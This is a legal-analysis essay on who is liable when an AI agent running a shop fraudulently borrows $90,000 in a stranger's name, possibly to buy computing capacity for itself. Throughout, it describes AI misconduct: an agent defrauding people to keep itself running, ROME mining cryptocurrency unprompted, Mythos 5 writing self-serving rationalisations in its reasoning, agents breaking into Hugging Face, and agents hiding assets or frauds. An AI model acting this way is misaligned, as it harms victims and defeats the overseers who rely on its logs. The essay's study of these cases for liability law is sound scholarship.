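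This fails in both versions because the agent told the lender that it was the stranger. The lender had no belief about the shop, and the owner had done nothing to create one. The lender would have a stronger claim if the owner had introduced the agent to it as the shop's finance manager and the agent had borrowed in the shop's name using invented sales figures. The owner would then probably be liable even if the agent had spent all the money on keeping itself running.

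The Restatement has another rule for a principal whose existence the outsider does not know about. It applies only if the principal has notice of what the agent is doing and fails to take reasonable steps to warn the outsider, and the shop owner learned of the loan too late to give a warning. The owner's later conduct could still matter in the stock version, which, unlike the compute version, leaves the owner with goods to keep. If the owner finds out where the money came from and keeps selling the goods, a court may treat this as ratification, meaning approval of the transaction after the event.

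### What the loan was for

The lender's claim against the owner in the compute version therefore depends mainly on the agent's purpose, which may be impossible to determine. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, discusses HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of a spaceship's crew after two of them agree to shut it down if it proves wrong about a fault. Vladeck argues that HAL had by then become the agent of no one. An agent that defies its principal and goes on a frolic of its own is no longer an agent in the conventional sense, so a machine that chooses its own course may weaken or end the agency relationship.

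That goes too far as a description of employment law. A driver who takes the employer's van on a frolic usually remains an employee. The frolic puts only that trip outside the scope of employment, and disobedience alone may not be enough to do so. HAL is also a doubtful example of a frolic. It tells one of the astronauts that the plan to deactivate it jeopardises the mission. If HAL meant this, it killed people to carry out the task it had been given, and a court applying section 7.07 could find that it intended to serve its principal.

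The same argument can be made for almost any resource an agent takes. Whatever the task, an agent is more likely to complete it if it keeps running and has more money and computing capacity. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. The argument is much weaker for a human thief. An employee who steals to pay the rent could say that having a home helps them get to work on time, but courts treat an employee's housing as the employee's own affair. An AI agent has no household to support, so computing capacity may look more like equipment for its work.

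Yao proposes that courts decide this from the interaction log, the record of what the user asked and what the agent did. A court would look for a human goal and a chain of declared subgoals or tool calls connecting it to the harmful step in ordinary means-end terms. If there is such a chain, the agent used an unauthorised means to an authorised end. If there is none, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim that it had never put to the user, it substituted an objective of its own, which Yao calls autonomous drift. The court would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions and whether it needed confirmation, but neither check determines whether the agent had drifted.

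This test is weak because one sentence could change the result. If the agent wrote "more capacity is needed to keep managing the shop" before applying for the loan, the chain would be complete. Anthropic's Mythos 5 favoured conclusions in its written reasoning that let it continue its task, which suggests that an agent might write such a sentence whether or not it was the real reason for the decision. The firms that control the log may also benefit from such a sentence, since Yao would make the developer liable for drift. Yao would require these firms to keep tamper-evident records and would let courts draw adverse inferences when records are missing or selective. Those rules deal better with altered logs than with a complete log full of rationalisations.

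A court could instead look at what the agent did with the capacity. The loan served the shop if the capacity was used to process the shop's orders, but probably didn't if it was used to run idle copies of the agent. This evidence is harder to fake, but section 7.07 concerns what the employee intended, and an agent that borrowed to help the shop might have stopped before the capacity was of any use.

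In close cases the burden of proof may matter more than any of this evidence. Under the rule quoted in *Rahman v. State*, the employer is responsible unless it clearly appears that the employee could not have been serving the employer, directly or indirectly. An owner would find that very hard to show when the loan paid for computing capacity. Suppose the agent wanted $9,000 of the $90,000 in capacity for the shop's orders and the rest for itself. A tenth of the loan might well be enough to count as serving the shop to an appreciable extent, and the owner could then be liable for all of it. If the lender instead had to prove that the agent meant to serve the shop, an incomplete log could be enough to defeat the claim.

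*Rahman* was about a car accident, and US courts have generally been less willing to find an employee's deliberate wrong within the scope of employment. The Supreme Court observed in 1998 that sexual harassment by an employee generally falls outside it, so it is uncertain how far a court would follow *Rahman*'s generous approach in a fraud case. Two juries could also read the same log and reach opposite conclusions about scope, even though the loss is the same either way.

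### Who the principal is

An agent's purpose has to be judged relative to a particular principal. In the compute version, for instance, the deployer might be the company that sold the agent its extra capacity. The loan would then have brought the deployer revenue but done nothing for the shop. Even so, an employer's gain does not prove that the employee intended it.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, considers two ways to identify the principal. A court could ask who sent the agent on the task, an approach Lior finds in Israel's agency statute. In the shop case, that would be the owner. Or a court could ask who was best able to monitor, guide and supervise the agent, which Lior considers closer to US law and better suited to AI. Lior expects the second approach to identify designers and manufacturers more often while a technology is new, and operators and owners more often as its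 use spreads. If several parties shared control, each would be liable to the victim for the whole loss.

Lior illustrates this with a security robot that runs over an infant in a shopping mall's car park. The mall is probably the principal if it set the robot's route and could monitor it remotely. The designer may be a second principal if it knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software. But a designer that ignores a known fault has been careless, and vicarious liability is not supposed to require proof of the defendant's own fault. If courts needed such facts to identify the principal, vicarious liability would be harder to distinguish from negligence.

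Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is not a model's principal once it has released the model's weights, just as a non-profit is not the principal of a young person it once trained for work. The non-profit is not vicariously liable if the trainee later commits a tort while working for someone else. The comparison is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

Other firms in the chain are even less plausible as principals. Ramakrishnan mentions a testing company that grossly failed to check a model for a tendency to commit fraud, and a supplier whose poorly chosen data produced that tendency. Neither assigns nor directs the agent's work. A victim might have good reason to sue them for their own carelessness, but calling them the agent's employer would greatly stretch the doctrine.

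Ramakrishnan also worries that vicarious liability could distort developers' incentives. A developer can try to stop users from misusing a dangerous capability by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by verifying users' identities before giving them access. If the developer is vicariously liable for the model's own negligence, it has some reason to choose the training even where identity checks would work as well or better. The objection has less force for fraud by the agent itself. Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has an advantage there, because it could make a developer pay for a purely financial loss that ordinary negligence law would leave with the victim.

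### Proposals to adapt the rule

Lior would deal with the compute version by removing the exclusion in the last part of section 7.07 for AI, because an AI agent cannot pursue an independent course of conduct. Lior argues that a human employee has a private life apart from work, but an AI agent is an agent the whole time it is switched on. On this view, it has no interests of its own, and any trouble comes from "excessive loyalty", when it takes bizarre or extreme measures to complete a task.

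This description of how agents behave was easier to defend in 2020. Excessive loyalty does not explain ROME's mining well. But Lior's conclusion could still work as a legal rule. One reason to limit an employer's liability is that employees have lives of their own, which employers do not control and should not have to police. An AI agent has no such life, so a court could refuse to limit liability even when the agent goes on a frolic. The shop owner would then be liable in both versions, including for behaviour that only the developer could have prevented.

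Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, would keep a limit but base it on risk. Huberman replies to Vladeck that employers are often liable for unauthorised acts, as in *Bushey*, and that the agency relationship need not end when a machine chooses its own course. Whoever deploys a machine would be liable for torts within the characteristic risk of giving it its task, a limit Huberman calls the scope of deployment. For a self-driving car, this would cover errors in driving. It might not cover a passenger's death from carbon monoxide if the car, experimenting with energy efficiency, started its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery.

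This test can be narrower than the purpose test as well as wider. In the garage example, the car was pursuing a goal its programmers had given it, yet the death may be outside the scope of deployment. A fraudulent loan for computing capacity serves no purpose of the owner, but it could be inside the scope if fraud is a characteristic risk of letting an agent handle a shop's finances. Huberman writes mainly about accidents that injure people or damage property, and leaves open whether the deployer should be the user or the company that distributes the machine. The lender's claim could therefore be against a small shop or a large technology firm.

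*Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in a handbook edited by Ernest Lim and Phillip Morgan, instead proposes a form of statutory vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings. The proposal responds to the concern that victims will lose protection as businesses replace employees with AI systems, which cannot commit torts. It rests on the principle that the law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old one.

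A statute would remove the objection that an AI agent is not a legal person, which matters most in England, but it would still need a rule on scope. If the legislature copied the rule for employees, the owner would be liable in the stock version and could escape liability in the compute version, just as an employer could if a human manager had taken out the loan for private purposes. That rule would treat the two employers alike but not their victims, because only the human manager's victim could still sue the person who lied.

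Yao accepts the scope limit and would shift liability to the developer. Under this approach, autonomous drift is a "computational frolic" that ends the user's liability completely. The developer becomes strictly liable under product liability law because it designed a system able to abandon the user's plan without checking first. Yao applies this to a companion chatbot that drifts, unprompted, into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. That victim suffers a physical injury, but the lender has lost only money, which the standard US product liability rule does not cover. In the compute version, Yao's approach would therefore release the shop owner and leave the lender to pursue a developer that probably owes it nothing under product liability law.

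### Agency law as a guide

Kolt makes more modest use of agency law, as do Riedl and Desai. Kolt draws on it, and on economists' work about principals and agents, to identify likely problems. An agent may know things its principal doesn't, has discretion over how to act, and may not be loyal. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very quickly and make decisions that are hard to interpret. Riedl and Desai compare an agent's implied authority, its power to do what a task reasonably requires, with the technical problem of getting an AI system to respect unstated wishes. They find that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with.

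Agency law avoids the difficulty about purpose when it is used as a guide to design. Under the Restatement, an agent must stay within its actual authority, which depends on what it reasonably believes the principal wants. No agent could reasonably believe that an ordinary shop owner wanted it to borrow in a stranger's name, whether for stock or for computing capacity. A developer could train an agent to follow that rule, and a deployer could enforce it by requiring approval for any loan. But an agent owes this duty to its principal, so if a human agent broke it, the shop owner could complain of disloyalty, while the lender would still have to find a tort for which somebody was liable.

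## Why suing the agent itself works for humans and fails for AI

If the shop's agent were a human manager who took out the loan for private purposes, the scope limit would probably release the shop owner, but the lender could still sue the manager. Under section 7.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, agents are liable to anyone they harm by their own torts. As Business Law Today explains, it makes no difference whether the agent was acting for a principal or whether the principal is liable too. Someone who drives carelessly on company business is personally liable to the person they hit, even if the company also has to pay. The victim can sue either or both, but can't collect more than the total judgment.

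The victim of a human agent can sue the agent, and can also sue the employer if the agent acted within the scope of employment. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so if its act falls outside that scope, the victim may have no one to sue. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the law treats animals in the same way, because the victim sues the owner or keeper rather than the animal.

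A legislature could allow lawsuits against AI agents. But the lender would gain little from suing an agent that has no money and nothing else a court could threaten to take away.

### When it matters who is liable

Economists who study liability ask which rule best encourages people to prevent harm. Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, compared making only the individual wrongdoer liable with making only the enterprise liable, and found that under some conditions both rules lead to the same amount of care. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, reports that Kornhauser's main condition is that agents or their insurers can pay every judgment in full, in which case the choice of rule has no economic effect. Sykes had reached the same result in a 1981 note.

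The reasoning is that an employer and an employee can divide the risk between themselves. A shop can promise to cover its manager's losses if the law makes the manager liable, and the manager can promise to reimburse the shop if the law makes the shop liable. They can therefore reach the same division under either rule, and whoever bears the risk has the same reason to prevent the fraud.

Sykes adds that this works only if bargaining takes little time and money. The parties may not bother to negotiate over a wrong that will probably never happen, and a promise to reimburse is worth little if it costs too much to enforce. Employers have long had a common-law right to recover from an employee what they pay for the employee's tort, but research from the 1940s and 1950s that Sykes cites found that they very rarely used it.

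An AI agent can't pay a judgment or make a binding promise to reimburse the shop owner. The owner and the deployer can still bargain over who bears the risk of fraud, but if the law makes neither of them liable, they have no risk to divide and the lender bears the whole loss.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people behave when they might cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they lose $30,000 either way. They therefore take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

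In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care someone takes, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, and L is the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. But a person whose assets, y, are less than L can lose only y. If they are strictly liable and consider only the average outcome, they will minimise x + p(x)y instead. The smaller y is, the less care they take, and below a certain level of y they take none.

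Suppose there is a 6% chance that the shop's manager will cause the $90,000 loss, and that a precaution costing $2,000 in money or effort would cut the chance to 2%. The expected loss falls from $5,400 to $1,800. The precaution saves $3,600 on average, which is more than it costs, but not everyone who might be liable will take it.

| Who is liable | Amount at stake | Expected payment without the precaution | Expected payment with it | Saving | Takes the precaution? |
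|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who can pay in full | $90,000 | $5,400 | $1,800 | $3,600 | Yes |
| Manager with $30,000 | $30,000 | $1,800 | $600 | $1,200 | No |
| AI agent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Shop owner who can pay in full | $90,000 | $5,400 | $1,800 | $3,600 | Yes |

A manager with less than $90,000 can still have good enough reason to take the precaution. It reduces the chance of losing everything by four percentage points, so it is worth $2,000 to anyone with at least $50,000 to lose. Under a negligence rule, the threshold falls to about $33,300, because a manager who takes reasonable care is not liable and the precaution therefore removes the whole 6% risk. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive than strict liability does. An agent with no assets has nothing to lose under either rule, so neither affects its behavior.

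Making the shop owner liable restores the incentive, even though liability still doesn't deter the agent. The owner could spend the $2,000 on a service that requires a person to approve every loan. Shavell notes that extending liability this way reduces risk only to the extent that the additional party has assets and can control whoever causes the harm, and a small shop may not have $90,000.

How much control the owner has depends partly on what the owner can see. According to Sykes, a principal who can easily observe an agent's behaviour can give orders and dismiss an agent who disobeys. A principal who can't observe it has to reward good outcomes and punish bad ones, and punishment has little effect on someone who is judgment-proof. The owner of an AI agent can't dock its pay, so the owner has to rely on observation and on limits built into the service. An AI agent's log may show more than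 most employers see of an employee's work. But *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law and AI, points out that people delegate to agents to avoid supervising every step.

Sykes also points out that if only the agent is liable and can't pay in full, the business's expected profit rises by the unpaid part of the judgment multiplied by the probability of the judgment. At a 6% risk, the gain is $3,600 for a shop whose manager has $30,000 and $5,400 for a shop with an AI agent. Firms may therefore deliberately choose judgment-proof agents, as a legal scholar noticed in 1935, but a shop that uses an AI agent gets this advantage without seeking it.

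### Human fraudsters who cannot pay

Many human fraudsters are judgment-proof too, so the lender's claim against a dishonest manager might also be worth very little. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for. The victim recovered nothing in 56% of cases, part of the loss in 29%, and all of it in only 15%. The typical loss in the United States and Canada was $110,000, close to the lender's $90,000. Victims sued in only a quarter of cases, although 82% of those lawsuits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim.

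These figures are a rough guide to the lender's chances. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had recently investigated, and the survey included only cases in which they were reasonably sure who had committed it. The victims were also the fraudsters' own employers, who probably knew more about them than an outside lender would.

US federal courts can also order convicted offenders to compensate their victims through restitution. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the Justice Department collected $2.9 billion, or less than 3%, of the $112.9 billion that offenders owed during fiscal years 2014 to 2016. The department had suspended collection on $100 billion because the offenders couldn't pay.

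But the GAO counted dollars rather than cases, so a few enormous orders can dominate its total. Lollar's *Empty Pockets and Empty Promises* (2025) puts the average federal restitution order at more than $3.3 million and explains that judges typically may not consider whether the defendant can pay. A $90,000 debt should be easier to collect than an order that size, but a lender that sues a human fraudster still has a good chance of getting nothing.

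The objection is therefore largely right about compensation, but it is much weaker about deterrence, because people have more to lose than their savings. Lollar describes how the government can take part of an offender's future wages, seize gifts of money and claim an interest in all of their property. Offenders can also lose their jobs, and 68% of perpetrators in ACFE's survey were dismissed. A manager with $30,000 in the bank needs only another $20,000 at stake to reach the $50,000 at which the precaution is worth taking, and losing a job could easily cost them that much.

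Deliberate fraud needs a stronger deterrent than carelessness does. Shavell's model covers accidents, where the person who causes the harm gains nothing from it, but a manager who steals and spends $90,000 and then loses $30,000 in savings is still $60,000 ahead. Shavell therefore includes criminal punishment, notably prison, among the remedies for people with too few assets for liability to deter them. ACFE found that victims referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Of those, 48% ended in a plea of guilty or no contest and 24% in a conviction at trial. Criminal punishment doesn't repay the lender, but the threat of it gives a penniless manager a reason not to commit the fraud.

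*Agents Aren't Agents* illustrates the difference with a seller who tells an estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human agent might refuse for fear of losing a licence or being sued. An AI agent without safeguards would write the description. One with safeguards might refuse, but only because somebody had built them in, not because it feared a penalty. The threat of liability can therefore make AI agents safer only by influencing the people and companies that control them.

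The paper also assumes that AI agents have no motive to preserve themselves, which is not true of the agent in the compute version. If that agent borrows to keep running, a credible threat to switch it off might influence it. But the owner or deployer can make that threat without tort law, and switching the agent off does not compensate the lender. The threat might also teach the agent to hide its frauds better.

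### Funds, deposits and cryptocurrency

Lawyers have dealt before with agents who could not own anything. Roman slaves had no legal personality, but a master could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to manage and trade with. Mukherjee and Chang explain that a creditor could sue the master for the full debt if the master had ordered the transaction. If the master had not ordered it but it related to managing the fund, the master was liable only up to the fund's value. According to FindLaw, the same limit applied to a son's debts.

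Suppose the shop owner gave the AI agent a $20,000 fund on similar terms. The owner did not order the loan, so the lender would recover at most $20,000. With only $20,000 at stake, the precaution would be worth just $800 to the owner, who would not spend $2,000 on it. In the compute version, the lender might not get even the $20,000, because the owner could argue that buying capacity for the agent had nothing to do with managing the fund. The Roman rule was also designed for people who knew they were trading with a slave, whereas the lender thought it was dealing with the stranger.

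In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that AI agents hold their own digital wallets and trade through smart contracts, which are programs that hold a payment and release it automatically once agreed conditions are met. Xu accepts that agents start with no assets and that nobody can shame, imprison or fine them in any meaningful way. Agents would therefore use their reputation as collateral, in the form of a public record of past performance that suffers if they default.

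A damaged reputation might deter an agent that needs future business, but it can't repay $90,000. Under Xu's scheme, an agent can create an identity for itself as soon as it starts running, so one with a ruined record might start again under another name. Smart contracts protect only those who agree to use them, and here the lender made an ordinary loan and the stranger made no agreement.

A cash deposit would be more useful to the lender. The agent has no money of its own, so the owner or the deployer would have to pay the deposit, and would lose it if the agent committed fraud. The deposit would work by giving that person or company a reason to prevent fraud. In the example, it would have to be at least $50,000 to make the precaution worthwhile and $90,000 to repay the lender in full.

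An agent might also acquire money without anyone's help. It can control cryptocurrency if it holds the private key, the secret code that authorises payments, and ROME has already mined some without instructions. The agent does not own the coins, because the law treats an AI system as property. They presumably belong to a person or company, although it may be unclear which. If someone can find the key in the agent's files, a court can order that person to hand it over. If only the agent can use the key, and it is running on computers that nobody has traced, the court cannot enforce a judgment against the coins. It also cannot jail the agent for refusing to reveal the key, as it could a person.

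If the agent took computing capacity, there may be nothing left to seize, because capacity it has already used cannot be resold.

### Property rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should have the basic private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, as companies already do. Their main concern is catastrophic conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would change little, but that economic rights would allow many small trades over a long period, and the prospect of further trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

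With such rights, the agent in the shop case could earn and keep money and buy computing capacity honestly, so it would have less reason to commit fraud. It would also have assets to lose. *Beyond Control*, a forum post defending the proposal, argues that all effective regulation depends on this.

The effect of this would depend on the agent's savings. An agent with $60,000 would have more at stake than the manager with $30,000, and if it cared about keeping the money, it would take the precaution. A new agent would still have nothing. Human debtors sometimes hide assets, but an agent that expected to lose a lawsuit might transfer its savings to a copy of itself with the same aims and memories. The court would then have to decide whether the copy was the same defendant.

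Giving an AI system property rights means giving it at least some legal personality. No single definition of a legal person prevents this in the United States. *Legal Personhood for Models*, a literature review, describes circular reasoning in the case law, where courts have treated something as a person because it could sue and be sued, although that is largely what being a legal person means. Idaho and Utah, however, have statutes that deny personhood to AI. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a law.

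Personhood could help the lender even if the agent had no money, because it would remove the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's objection to vicarious liability. The lender would then have a good claim against the shop owner in the stock version. Huberman would get the same result without personhood by treating autonomous machines as "pure legal agents", a new category whose conduct could make their deployers liable although the machines had no rights or duties. In the compute version, the lender would still face the question of scope.

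### The liability shield

The most serious objection to electronic personhood is that it could protect the people who profit from the agent. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made this argument in a 2017 article on synthetic persons. A developer or deployer could set up each agent as a separate person, give it very little money and tell victims to sue the agent. Owners can already do something similar with companies, because shareholders are not normally liable for a company's debts. Shavell observed in 1986 that US states typically set no minimum for a company's starting capital.

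Sykes's formula can be used to estimate what such a shield would be worth. If each agent had $5,000 and a 6% chance of causing a $90,000 loss, its backers would avoid $5,100 of expected liability. A deployer with 10,000 such agents would avoid $51 million. Since its prices would not have to cover the losses it caused, it could undercut more careful competitors. Sykes shows that an industry in this position grows too large, because its customers pay less than the full cost of its services.

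A legislature could require each agent to hold $90,000. Shavell explains that such minimum-asset rules exclude people who could pay for the average harm they cause but not the worst case. With the precaution, the shop's agent causes an expected loss of $1,800, but its owner would have to set aside 50 times as much. Compulsory insurance could avoid this by turning a rare large loss into a regular premium.

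Courts could also ignore the agent's separate personality and make its backers pay, as they sometimes do with shareholders when they "pierce the corporate veil". Or a statute could make the agent liable in addition to its backers, as section 7.01 makes a human agent liable without releasing the principal. Either way, personhood would no longer shield the backers. But an agent with no savings would add nothing to what the lender could collect, and the lender would still need a legal ground for making the backers pay.

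## Claims against developers and users for their own conduct

The lender can also sue people for what they did themselves. It might accuse the shop owner, the deployer, the fine-tuner or the developer of fraud or hacking, of carelessness, or of selling a defective product. None of these claims depends on whether the agent meant to serve the shop, so the lender's chances should be about the same in the compute version as in the stock version. Fraud and hacking claims require a guilty human, though, and the law on careless conduct and defective products mostly covers injury to people and damage to property, while the lender has lost only money.

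### Fraud and hacking by a human

Nobody in the shop case knew about the loan until afterwards, so the lender has no claim in deceit against the owner or any of the firms. It would have one if the owner had read the application, seen the false name and told the agent to send it. It might also have one if the owner had suspected fraud and told the agent to stop reporting where its money came from. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird's advice to companies, warns that it can satisfy a requirement of knowledge. A vague awareness that AI agents sometimes misbehave would not be enough, because the Supreme Court in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which the firm cites, required a belief that the fact very probably existed and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

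The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US statute against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue under the Act, generally if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Other provisions cover fraud and damage, including one that requires only recklessness about the damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that this provision could apply to a company that disables a capable model's safeguards and runs it connected to outside networks, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

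They rely on cases in which software did more than its makers intended. In *United States v. Morris*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a judge let a claim go ahead against the carmaker, whose remote software update had unintentionally damaged a vehicle's system. But under this provision, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Porsche meant to reach its customers' cars and Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet and the shop owner never thought about the lender's computers.

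According to Alston & Bird, a user who orders a hack is clearly responsible for it, but if the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking abilities, a court may ask how predictable the break-in was. They consider the human's intent hardest to prove when the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated. The shop owner's instruction was vague, but nothing about running a shop suggests hacking. A June 2026 executive order told federal prosecutors to prioritize cases of hacking with AI but did not change what the statute requires.

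The CFAA also fits the loan badly. If the agent filled in a form that was open to the public, it lied to the lender but did not obviously access a computer without authorization. Logging in with the stranger's stolen password would come much closer to a violation. Even then, the lender might not recover the $90,000, because the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the Act's definition of loss concerns technological harm, such as the cost of repairing corrupted files.

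### Careless development and use

The lender can base a negligence claim on a lack of reasonable care, even if no one knew about the loan. Courts often judge care with a formula from a 1947 decision by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. In the earlier example, a service that requires human approval for every loan costs $2,000 and prevents an expected loss of $3,600, or $3,800 including the stranger's costs. By this test, an owner who knew about the service and did not use it was careless. The deployer may have been more careless, since it could have built the same control once for all its customers.

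Some scholars doubt that negligence can work when nobody can predict what an AI agent will do. Herbosch replies in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that the law requires defendants to foresee only the general kind of harm. It is enough to foresee that an agent with access to money might get more of it dishonestly, without foreseeing who would be harmed or that the agent would want computing capacity. Ramakrishnan considers fraud by AI agents readily foreseeable because advanced models have shown highly deceptive tendencies in tests.

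A defendant may also argue that the agent's deliberate fraud broke the causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the loss. Courts usually reject this argument if the risk of such a wrong is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, the Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that someone who keeps anthrax owes a duty to guard against its theft and use for murder. Loan approval requirements exist mainly to stop improper borrowing, so the agent's fraud should not excuse anyone who left them out. Software is also unlikely to count as an independent wrongdoer.

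Herbosch similarly expects that a deployer's carelessness will seldom release a careless developer from liability, because making someone else's negligence possible can itself be negligent. The lender would still have to prove whose carelessness caused the loss, which may be hard with four parties involved.

### The rule against recovering purely financial loss

The lender can therefore reasonably argue that somebody was careless. Its main problem is that US negligence law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss.

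The leading case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), also involved a lender. An accounting firm carelessly approved the accounts of a company that was in fact insolvent. Ultramares relied on those accounts, lent the company money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that the firm was not liable to Ultramares in negligence. He feared that one careless mistake could otherwise expose accountants to claims of unpredictable size from an unlimited number of people.

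The rule also covers careless acts. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), workers at a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat temporarily lost the use of it. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover from the dry dock because they did not own the propeller and their contract with the boat's owner gave them no claim against whoever damaged it.

The result would be different if the agent had damaged the lender's property. Suppose it had ordered dangerous chemicals for the shop, and they had burned down the lender's office next door. The lender could sue for the building and for the business it lost during repairs. Even if the owner had left out the same approval step and the loss were the same size in both cases, only the fire would give the lender an ordinary negligence claim.

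This weakens the owner's incentive to take care as well as the lender's chance of compensation. An owner who owes no duty expects to pay the lender nothing whether or not they buy the approval service, so they have no more financial reason to buy it than a penniless AI agent would.

Ramakrishnan calls this kind of situation a "remedial black hole". Almost everyone would agree that the victim should have a remedy against a careless developer, but the standard rules on duty provide none. In another example, a store's "detention bot" locks the doors and seizes suspected shoplifters. If the bot malfunctions and detains an innocent shopper, the shopper may have no claim against a developer who failed to test it, because most courts require intent for false imprisonment.

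Courts accept these limits on negligence partly because separate torts cover deliberate wrongs. A human who defrauds a lender or locks up a shopper is liable for doing so, even if the people who carelessly made it possible are not. When an AI agent does the same thing, there is no one to sue for the deliberate wrong.

### A duty to guard against fraud by AI

Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss as far too broad, and considers even a duty to avoid helping others commit fraud too broad. For example, a programmer might teach a young person to code, and the student might then use those skills to cheat people online. Suing the programmer would be unfair unless the programmer had strong and specific reasons to expect this.

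The proposed duty is therefore narrower, requiring AI developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. Other firms, such as those that test models or supply training data, might owe more limited duties, perhaps only to avoid gross negligence. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not be liable, even if its agent committed fraud.

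One argument for this duty is that many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. A claimant must normally show that they relied on a statement to hold someone to it, and Ramakrishnan accepts that victims will struggle to do so here. But governments may have relied on the promises when deciding not to regulate. The argument applies only to companies that made promises, not to a fine-tuner or a shop owner who made none.

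A better argument is that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to commit fraud. That explains why a developer should owe more than the programming teacher, and it applies even if the company never made a public promise. Ramakrishnan adds that courts created privacy torts when existing law fell too far behind what people thought right, and that they have been more willing to protect people from financial loss when one party depends heavily on another's care.

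There is some support in a decision by New York's highest court, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee defrauded a third party, and the court let a negligent supervision claim against the bank go ahead, although a dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely financial. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud.

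Negligent supervision falls under section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which makes a principal liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. The principal can be liable even if the agent acted outside the scope of employment, so in the compute version it would not matter that the agent wanted the money for itself.

Although Section 7.05 is written for human agents, the mistakes it lists fit the shop case well, because the owner selected the agent, the developer trained it, and the deployer decided how anyone could control it. A court could also treat these mistakes as ordinary negligence, which includes carelessness with tools. But *Moore* allowed recovery of a purely financial loss in a case about an employee, and a court might refuse to extend that to carelessness with software. The lender would have to persuade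 the court that an agent that can deceive people is more like the bank's employee than like a faulty accounting program.

The claimant would also have to show that the defendant had reason to suspect this agent. A developer with results like those from Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 incident could hardly claim to be surprised by later misconduct of that kind. But that incident involved a hacking exercise rather than a loan application, and few shop owners read such reports. A rule based on warning signs may also discourage developers from looking for them, an effect Ramakrishnan worries liability in general will have. Asking what the developer should have known reduces this problem, but a court may struggle to determine what a test nobody ran would have shown.

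The proposed duty might not protect both victims equally. Ramakrishnan is confident that it covers fraud that meets every element of deceit, including reasonable reliance by the victim, but is less sure that it covers victims who should not have believed the agent. A lender that handed over $90,000 without checking the applicant's identity might be one of those victims. The stranger did not rely on anything the agent said, and would have to argue that a human who used their name this way would have committed a crime.

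### Fraud as evidence of carelessness

Even if a court recognised the duty, the lender would still have to prove that the developer breached it. The developer holds the training and test records, and the lender may struggle to find an expert to explain them. As Ramakrishnan points out, many independent specialists used to work for the large AI companies and may still own shares in them. Others need the companies' permission to study their models.

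Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a model's clearly flawed behaviour would be enough evidence of carelessness for the case to go to a jury. A court could define a malfunction as seriously harmful conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. The definition could also include conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety.

The proposal resembles the rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court did not require the passer-by to explain how it fell, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Many US states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

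Under the proposal, the lender could take its claim to a jury by proving that the agent had committed fraud. The jury could then, but need not, find the developer careless, and the developer could respond with evidence of its testing and safeguards. The doctrine would help only if the court had already recognised a duty covering the loss, so the lender would need both of Ramakrishnan's changes.

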